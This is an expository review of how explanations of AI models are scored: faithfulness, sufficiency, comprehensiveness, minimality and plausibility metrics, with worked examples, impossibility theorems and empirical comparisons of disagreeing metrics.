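# When scores for AI explanations disagree: faithfulness, sufficiency, minimality and plausibility

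## How explanations are scored and what disagreement means

AI models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so the people who build and use them often cannot tell why a model produced a given output. Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, tries to find out why. An explanation can be highlighted words, a diagram of internal components or a sentence in English. A doctor might use one to check that a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use one to trace a mistake to its source.

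Explanations can be wrong, so researchers score them on several criteria (properties an explanation might have). Most criteria have more than one metric (a specific way of computing a score). The same explanation often scores well on one metric and badly on another.

### Four forms of explanation

Much of the literature concerns explanations that highlight parts of the input. An attribution gives every input feature, such as each word in a text, an importance score, while a rationale selects a subset of the input. Evaluators often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the few highest-scoring words.

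A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. A much-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which examined how the small language model GPT-2 finishes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The paper traced the correct answer, "Mary", to groups of attention heads, the units that move information between word positions. These include "Name Mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output.

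Individual neurons and heads tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where x is a vector of activations, each v is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active (usually zero), b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Their dictionaries held 64 times as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, and the leftover ε still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. A person or another language model then writes a short description of each feature, and the description is the explanation.

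Models can also explain their own answers in ordinary prose. These explanations are the easiest to read, but the way a model produces them does not guarantee that they are true.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the reasons people would give. The terms are older, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping them strictly separate when many papers conflated them. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

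Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warned against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but every highlight would misreport what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes both the distinction and the graded view from them.

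Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not it is true. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, think people cannot make sense of an explanation unless it is somewhat plausible. They add that a faithful explanation that looks absurd is evidence of a fault in the model. Implausibility is useful for finding such faults, but only after someone has established faithfulness by other means.

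### Scores for highlighted words

The two best-known faithfulness metrics for rationales come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let s(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class when it reads the full text x. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(rationale removed)

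An explanation is sufficient if the parts it names reproduce the output when everything else is removed. The sufficiency metric is the drop in probability when only those parts are kept, so lower is better, and 0 means that the highlighted words did as well as the whole text. Comprehensiveness measures necessity, or whether the output changes when the named parts are removed, so a large drop is good. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

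Researchers measure plausibility separately, by comparing a rationale with the words that human annotators marked. One such measure is token F1, which combines precision (the share of the rationale's words that the annotator also marked) with recall (the share of the annotator's words that the rationale includes). It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match.

A rationale that highlights the entire text explains nothing, yet it gets a sufficiency of exactly 0 and about as much comprehensiveness as any rationale can have. Evaluators therefore need minimality, the criterion that an explanation should contain nothing unnecessary. They usually approximate it by counting words or components, and often call this measure sparsity or compactness.

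### Scores for circuits

With circuits the evaluator switches off parts of the network instead of deleting words. This is ablation: replacing a component's activity with zeros, an average or values from another input (a choice that itself affects the score). Let m be some measure of how well the network performs the behaviour, such as the gap between its raw scores for "Mary" and "John". Write M for the full model, C for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues use

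faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. This is a test of sufficiency, though circuit researchers call it faithfulness. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, points out that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals, finding the parts that help performance and finding every part that affects it, whether by helping or hurting. It therefore splits the metric into one that rewards high scores and one that penalises any distance from 1.

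The second standard circuit metric swaps the circuit for its complement, C̄, which is everything outside it:

completeness score = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A lower score is better when measuring how well the network performs the behaviour without the circuit, because removing the right circuit should stop the behaviour. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on this measure.

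An explanation is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. The complement score takes little computation but only approximates this. The original test in *Interpretability in the Wild* was much stricter and required the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike after the removal of any subset of the circuit's parts. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of parts, so the researchers could only test a sample. To test minimality, they looked for a set of other parts for each component whose removal would make that component's contribution visible.

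### Written reasons, feature descriptions and two further criteria

These formulas do not apply neatly to explanations written in prose. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) describes a question with the possible answers "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and a written reason saying that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. A sufficiency test would hide the question and ask a model to choose an answer from the reason alone. But the writer meant the reason to be read with the question, so hiding the question changes the task. On the dataset containing this example, models that saw both were 5–12% more accurate than models that saw only the reason. A written reason may therefore score poorly on sufficiency only because it was written, as is normal, to be read with the question.

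The usual metric for SAE features is a description score, an automated measure of how well the written description predicts where the feature is active. A high score means the description fits the feature, but the score doesn't measure whether the model uses that feature for anything.

Simulatability is whether an explanation helps a person or another model predict what the explained model will do on new inputs. Pinto and Paquette regard such prediction tasks as a test of both faithfulness and understanding, so a bad result could come from a false explanation or a confused reader.

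Stability is whether an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase. Pinto and Paquette call it a prerequisite for faithfulness. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that some models change their behaviour sharply between similar inputs, so an accurate explanation of such a model has to change too.

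### "Completeness" and "fidelity"

Two of the terms above are used inconsistently across the literature. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, uses "completeness" for how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers ("the whole truth") and "correctness" for faithfulness ("nothing but the truth"). Circuit researchers use "completeness" for the complement score. In work on attributions, it can mean that the importance scores add up, with the total conserved from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues use both the circuit and attribution senses in a single paper.

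"Fidelity" also has several meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for how accurately a simple model, such as a decision tree, copies the decisions of a complicated one. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use it for sufficiency and comprehensiveness together. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) merges correctness and completeness under the name, on the grounds that nobody can measure either in isolation, and Subhash and colleagues note that some authors even use it for stability. Two papers that report opposite results about "fidelity" may therefore have measured unrelated things.

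### A worked example

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains word A or word B, and 0 otherwise. One text contains A, B and a third word, C, which the model ignores. A human annotator asked to highlight the evidence would choose C.

Suppose the explanation is {A}. The model still outputs 1 when it sees A alone, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect, and no shorter explanation would work. But when the evaluator deletes A, word B still triggers the output, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is the worst result for that metric. Adding B to the explanation keeps sufficiency at 0 and raises comprehensiveness to 1.

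If the model instead needs both A and B, the scores for {A} are reversed. A alone gives an output of 0, so sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst value. Deleting A also reduces the output to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best value.

| Highlighted words | Sufficiency, OR (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness, OR (1 is best) | Sufficiency, AND (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness, AND (1 is best) | Token F1 with annotator |
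|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The annotator's word scores perfectly on plausibility but is useless as an explanation of the model. The last row is more worrying because adding C to {A, B} raises plausibility from 0 to 0.5 and worsens only minimality, leaving the explanation no worse on the two faithfulness metrics.

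Minimality is also ambiguous under the OR rule. If the aim is to reproduce the output, B is redundant once A is included. But the minimality test in *Interpretability in the Wild* allows the evaluator to remove one word before checking whether the other matters, and by that test both words are necessary.

The same logic holds inside networks. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several connections feed an OR gate, a circuit needs to include only one of them to get the best faithfulness score. When they feed an AND gate, it needs only one to get the best complement score. A circuit can therefore have a perfect complement score and still omit half of the mechanism. OR-type redundancy also occurs in real models. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that switching off all of the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 reduced performance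 by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

### Three things that people call disagreement

In papers, "disagreement" between metrics can mean a low correlation, a rank reversal, or a high score on one metric and a low score on another for the same explanation. Any of these can occur without the others.

Correlation concerns a whole collection of explanations. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

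tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. Four explanations make six pairs. If two metrics order five of those pairs alike and one differently, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means the metrics order a quarter of all pairs differently. Low sufficiency scores and high comprehensiveness scores are both good, so one of the two needs its sign flipped before the calculation.

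A rank reversal occurs when one explanation in a pair scores better on one metric and the other scores better on a second. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) discusses a logical formula that produces one. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains both A and B, or both C and D, and that this text contains all four. The highlight {A, B} has perfect sufficiency but the worst comprehensiveness, because C and D can still trigger the output. The highlight {A, C} has the worst sufficiency but perfect comprehensiveness, because the remaining B and D can't trigger it. Both highlights contain two words, so size doesn't favor either. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) treat two metrics as non-equivalent if even one such pair exists. One pair shows that the metrics can conflict. Tau reflects how often they do,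 so one reversal among thousands of pairs would barely change it.

A single explanation can score high on one metric and low on another. Carton and colleagues report a real case of the OR example, an abusive Wikipedia comment in which the annotator marked one insult and missed another. Sufficiency was high because the marked words alone kept the model's probability at its full level, but comprehensiveness was low because deleting them lowered it by only 0.001. We can infer little about rankings from such a gap, because every explanation in a collection could score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness while both metrics put them in the same order, for a tau of 1. The gap also depends on the metrics' scales. Both metrics could in theory run from 0 to 1, but the same team found that they occupied quite separate ranges in practice.

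### Possible causes

When two scores disagree, the metrics may measure different properties, one of them may measure its property badly, or there may be a real trade-off, so that no explanation can score well on both. We need evidence to tell these cases apart because they require different responses.

The obvious explanation for the disagreement in the OR example is that the scores measure different properties. "A is enough for this output" is true and "this output depends on A" is false, but the highlight {A} does not specify which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most differences among faithfulness metrics for highlighted inputs are of this type. If they are right, better measurement will not remove the disagreement, and the metric has to be chosen for the intended use. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a list of changes that will all work, with a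 scientist searching a model for new biology, who can tolerate some false leads but does not want to miss anything.

Some differences between scores come from measurement error. Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score then partly reflects the model's reaction to unusual input. A model's default answer can also distort the score. Carton and colleagues' classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment scored as almost perfectly sufficient. When they rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness against the model's output on empty text, the high sufficiency of the harmless comments largely disappeared, as did a gap in comprehensiveness between the two classes of a fact-checking dataset. Similar gaps in two other datasets remained, so this bias did not cause them.

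The most likely real trade-off is between size and faithfulness. When Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit small enough for people to label by hand, they settled for 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. But a poor score for one small circuit does not show that a better one is impossible. Arora and colleagues found that tracing neurons at a different point inside the same network blocks made circuits about 100 times smaller. With an improved attribution method, around 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and complement scores on a grammar task. Some of the low faithfulness that had seemed to result from small size therefore came from the choice of units and the search method.

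## What has been proved about conflicts between criteria

The formula "(A and B) or (C and D)" showed that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two highlights in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result for three metrics at once, and trace the reversals to particular choices in each metric's design. Other proofs address conflicts between whole criteria, such as whether an explanation can be both short and completely faithful.

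### A common form for faithfulness metrics

To make metrics comparable, Shanklin and colleagues write each one in three parts:

score = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model and the weight of each. The assessment, ℓ, turns the model's scores on the original and altered inputs into a value that is higher when the scores support the explanation. The aggregation, A, combines these values into a single score, usually by averaging them.

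Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use one altered text, x′, so no averaging is needed. The assessment is s(x) − s(x′) for comprehensiveness and s(x′) − s(x) for sufficiency, whose sign is flipped so that higher is better.

The rewritten version must rank every pair of explanations the same way the original metric does. Also, the only information the assessment may use from the model is its scores on the two inputs. Eight well-known metrics fit these rules and fall into three families.

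| Family | Metric | What the evaluator does | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Perturbs the input | The attribution predicts the size of each change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of features | Sets with more total importance cause larger drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Deletes the highlighted features | The score falls |
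| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Scrambles features in order, most important first | The score falls quickly |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Adds noise to the top features | The score moves, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Keeps only the highlighted features | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Restores features to a blurred image, most important first | The score recovers quickly |
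| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Adds noise to all the other features | The score barely moves |

Metrics within a family can still disagree. If disturbing a top-ranked feature raises the model's score, the explanation does worse on the area over the perturbation curve, where only drops count in its favour, but better on the prediction gap, where any change does.

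### Three metrics with three different winners

The reversal proof uses infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where φ is the list of importance scores and I is the amount by which the evaluator changes each feature. The product φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the bracket contains the drop that occurs. Lower is better.

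Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions for a model with four features, each on or off, using the top two features of each attribution as its highlight. The model scores 20 when all four features are on. Turning off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and turning off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The model scores 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. To measure infidelity, the evaluator turns off one feature at a time.

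| Importance of features 1–4 | Highlight | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric, and any two metrics rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. The first attribution has a perfect infidelity score but ranks last on the other two metrics.

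The scores disagree because the features interact. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, yet features 1 and 2 achieve almost nothing by themselves. Turning off one feature at a time doesn't reveal this. Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the highlighted pair of features, and comprehensiveness by deleting that pair, which leaves only the other two. The sufficiency of features 1 and 2 is therefore the comprehensiveness of features 3 and 4, which is why 19 appears twice.

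This model is fairly ordinary. Turning on a feature never lowers its score, all three highlights are the same size, and dividing every number by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities. But the researchers built it to produce reversals, so it doesn't show how often the metrics disagree on real models.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a certain ideal attribution exists, and from this seems to prove the opposite, that one attribution can be the best possible on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including insertion and a version of infidelity. By the paper's definition of the ideal attribution, if one set of features has more total importance than another, removing the first set must change the output at least as much as removing the second.

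No attribution can do this for the four-feature model. Because the single-feature drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1, the attribution must rank the features in order from 1 to 4, so features 1 and 2 must together outweigh features 3 and 4. But removing features 1 and 2 causes a drop of 14 points, and removing features 3 and 4 causes a drop of 19. The two results are therefore compatible. The ideal attribution does exist for some models, such as one that adds up a separate positive contribution from each feature, and for those models the ten metrics agree on which attribution is best.

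Guo and colleagues could not solve for the ideal attribution directly, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, it had the best overall scores on the ten metrics. An explanation can evidently improve on many metrics at once, even if none is best on all of them.

### Is faithfulness a single property?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreements like these arise because faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation's claim about the model should be accurate, but the explanation does not specify what that claim is. This is true of attributions as well as of highlights like {A} in the OR example. An attribution could be a prediction of how much the score will change, a ranking, or just a way of picking the top few features. There are other possible readings of the disagreements. One is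 that the concept itself is contested, as with fairness, where people hold rival ideas of what the word means. Another is that the metrics are noisy measures of a single quantity, so better measurement would bring them together.

There is a strong case that the metrics define different quantities, rather than giving noisy measurements of the same one. The common form reproduces each metric exactly, and the differences remain. The four-feature model has no sampling error, yet the highest-scoring explanation still differs across the three metrics.

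The case against the "contested concept" reading is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight metrics use the model's scores on altered inputs as their standard of accuracy, but the common form admits only metrics that do. They mention a rival view, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, but the table could not have included a metric based on that view. The form also excludes tests that alter the model itself, apparently including the circuit ablations described earlier, so their conclusion covers only attributions and rationales. They also accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may turn out to be matters of measurement error.

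Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete". They wanted to complete it with a single standard for everyone, that an explanation must match the causal account people infer from it. Shanklin and colleagues would instead set the standard according to how the explanation is used, and they try this approach on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

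### Attributions that add up but do not predict

If an attribution doesn't fix its own claim, people may rely on a claim that the method never guaranteed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a danger with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods. Both methods compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. Both are also complete, in the attribution sense of the word:

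φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The importance scores of the p features add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its usual output on the baseline. The methods are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Users often want to know something else, such as whether the output would rise if a feature went up slightly, or whether it would change at all. A loan applicant needs the first answer, and a developer checking whether a model relies on an X-ray's watermark needs the second. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test in which the user looks at the attribution and chooses between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". They judge the test by its accuracy on the worst model of each type. Someone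 who ignores the attribution and answers "rising" with probability p is right with probability p on rising models and 1 − p on falling ones, so the two accuracies add up to 1. They prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better accuracy than such guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model f outputs the feature's value, z. Model g outputs 3z until z reaches 0.5, and 2 − z after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But if the feature increases slightly from 1, the output of f rises and the output of g falls.

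The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that bend between the input and the baseline, as g does. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The plain gradient, which is the slope of the model at the input, is also reliable for infinitesimally small changes. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because they depend on the model's behaviour near a distant baseline.

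Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, since a worst-case result might not matter in practice if the bad models never occurred. They found that the methods can fail on average too, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. As an example of the mistake in applied work, they cite a clinical-trial analysis in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values (the quantity SHAP computes) close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question exactly and then running the model many times on the changes of interest.

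### Limits on short explanations

The conflict between size and faithfulness has its own theorems. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the model f. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The complexity gap theorem states that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

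where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language, then f and g give different outputs on at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be the larger of the two.

But being wrong on one input may be a very small error. Suppose a model reads 1,000 bits and always outputs 0, except for one arbitrary pattern of bits that makes it output 1. Specifying the pattern takes about 1,000 bits, so the model is much more complex than the explanation "it always outputs 0". Yet that explanation is wrong on only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The error hardly matters if the pattern never comes up, but if someone planted the pattern as a trigger, the explanation leaves out the most important fact about the model.

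Rao distinguishes worst-case error from average error over the inputs that occur in practice. The gap theorem by itself puts no useful limit on the average. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error, but the gap theorem is not enough to support this if "negligible" refers to average error.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the trade-off. For an input x and an output y, they prove that

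−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives y. The first term is the log perplexity, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the output that occurred. The explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each (7 for plain English text), and the third term is a small correction. On the right, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds on average over the inputs and outputs from the environment. Log perplexity plus the length of the explanation therefore cannot fall much below the complexity of the environment.

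The result applies only if e is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could use e to compute the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision. A program with e can then compress y by giving shorter codes to outputs to which the model assigns higher probability, so that the code for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. Since e and this code are enough to produce y, their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces y, leaving a constant aside. If that program needs 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 4,000 bits, e must be nearly 6,000 bits long, or around 850 characters, again ignoring the constant.

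Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma because a complex environment, a good model, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They would give up complete faithfulness. A model's own weights explain it with complete faithfulness, but there are too many for anyone to read. A small model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 56 billion bits, and a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. A long explanation with a regular pattern would not help, because a short program could replace it, and the theorem rules out short explanations.

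The inequality does not fully establish this conclusion. Nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment. Suzuki and Wang infer that it is high for language because good text generation arrived only with very large models, and they call this a hypothesis. Also, a program can always write out y in full, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of the output. For a single prompt, the inequality therefore cannot show that an explanation must be much longer than the output itself, which may be millions of bits for an image but is only a few paragraphs for a typical chatbot answer. The true minimum could be far longer, but this inequality does not prove that it is.

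Most explanations are also not meant to be completely faithful. A circuit covers only one behaviour, and a highlight covers only one input. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work, so their theorem does not justify a low faithfulness score for a particular circuit.

An explanation can be much shorter if it makes the model's decision very likely instead of guaranteeing it. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, noted that sufficiency and simplicity often conflict, particularly for logical methods, which list enough features to guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. One alternative they discuss is to measure the probability that the decision stays the same when the other features vary as they do in the data. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of 101 yes-or-no features, all "yes" for the input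 in question. An explanation needs 51 of them to guarantee the decision, but only 16 to make it 95% likely if the others behave like independent fair coin tosses. In their experiments, slightly weaker guarantees also allowed simpler explanations.

### Kinds of minimality

Minimality also has more than one exact meaning. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four kinds of minimality for circuits, ordered from weakest to strongest. All four assume that faithfulness is a pass-or-fail test and that the circuit passes it.

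- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one part whose removal makes it fail.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of parts makes it fail.
- It is cardinally minimal if no circuit with fewer parts passes.

The example is a toy network with two binary inputs, a and b, and six parts. Part 1 outputs b, parts 2 and 3 each output a, parts 4 and 5 each output "a XOR b" (1 if exactly one of a and b is 1), and part 6 always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Identical pairs cancel, so the network outputs b, and a faithful circuit must also output b for every input.

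| Parts in the circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3, part 1 does all the computation, and parts 2 and 3 only cancel each other. A researcher who checked this circuit by removing one part at a time would still conclude that all three were essential. The circuit of parts 2 and 4 needs both of its parts, but it computes b indirectly, though a single part could do so.

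Circuits that meet a stronger standard of minimality usually take more work to find. In a network with n parts, known procedures need about log n faithfulness tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit and up to about n² to find a locally minimal one. Finding the smallest circuit by brute force means testing every subset of the parts.

One pass through the network is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it fail. The pass removes each part that the circuit can do without. The test is not monotonic on the toy network, because part 1 is faithful alone but not together with part 2. Many tests on real networks may not be monotonic either, because some components counteract the behaviour and adding one can move a circuit's score away from the full model's. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter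 test is monotonic under certain conditions. This test requires the circuit to match the network across continuous ranges of inputs and of the values that replace the ablated parts.

A circuit that is minimal under one faithfulness test may be too small to pass another. On an image classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset, Hadad and colleagues compared circuits that matched the network on sampled inputs with circuits proved to match it everywhere in a small region around those inputs. The first group averaged 16.5 filters (the units of this type of network), but only 46.5% of them matched the network across the whole region. The proved circuits all did, and averaged 19.2 filters, though each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. The proved circuits were slightly larger on average on all four datasets tested, so ranking circuits by size would have placed the less reliable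 ones first.

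## Comparing scores on highlighted inputs and written reasons

The proofs show that metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, but not how often this happens on real models. To measure that, researchers apply several metrics to the same explanations and compare the results. Early studies used highlighted images, texts and tables, and more recent ones use the reasons that language models write.

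### Highlighted images, texts and tables

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied metrics for the faithfulness of saliency maps, which show attributions as heatmaps over an image. They found little consistency in how researchers calculated these metrics, and the differences could significantly change the scores. They also borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, where a questionnaire counts as reliable if, for example, different questions about the same trait put people in a similar order. They found that the metrics could be unreliable by these tests when applied to individual maps, and concluded that rankings of attribution methods based on such metrics can be untrustworthy.

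Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared six metrics on text classifiers. Their opening example is the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They explained a classifier's output on this review with four attribution methods, then ranked the attributions twice, once by sufficiency and once by the fraction of words that must be deleted, in order of importance, to change the classifier's decision.

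| Attribution method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by fraction of words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered texts) | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission (deletes each word in turn) | 1 | 4 |
| Saliency map (uses the gradient) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |

Only one of the six pairs is in the same order in both columns, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. The example is a single sentence that the researchers picked to show the problem, so it can't be used to estimate the typical level of agreement.

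To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues measured each metric's diagnosticity, the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two attributions. They needed pairs in which they knew which attribution was more faithful, so they paired attributions from real methods with importance scores drawn at random, assuming the real one would almost always be more faithful. They estimated diagnosticity from 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT (a pretrained language model) and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

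| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average runs of the model per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does confidence track importance as words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation (does confidence fall more for more important words?) | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words deleted before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
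| Whether deleting the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

A metric that assigned scores at random would reach 50%. The last metric falls far below that because deleting one word rarely changes the model's decision. Both attributions therefore usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and need few runs of the model.

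Even these two metrics failed to rank the real attribution first in about a quarter of the pairs. Diagnosticity is also a poor guide to whether two metrics agree. If two metrics each rank the wrong attribution first in 25% of pairs, they never disagree when they fail on the same pairs, but they disagree half the time when they always fail on different ones. Most users want a metric to rank real attributions against each other, and a metric that can tell real attributions from random numbers may still do that badly.

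Chan and colleagues prove that if the real attribution is more faithful with probability above 1 − ε, the error in the estimated diagnosticity is below ε. They assume ε is small but do not measure it. The test is also somewhat circular, because about a third of the real attributions came from LIME and word omission, which find important words by altering the text, much as the metrics do. If a classifier reacts strangely to missing words, that reaction may affect both the attribution and the metric. The other two thirds came from gradient-based methods, so this can't explain the whole result.

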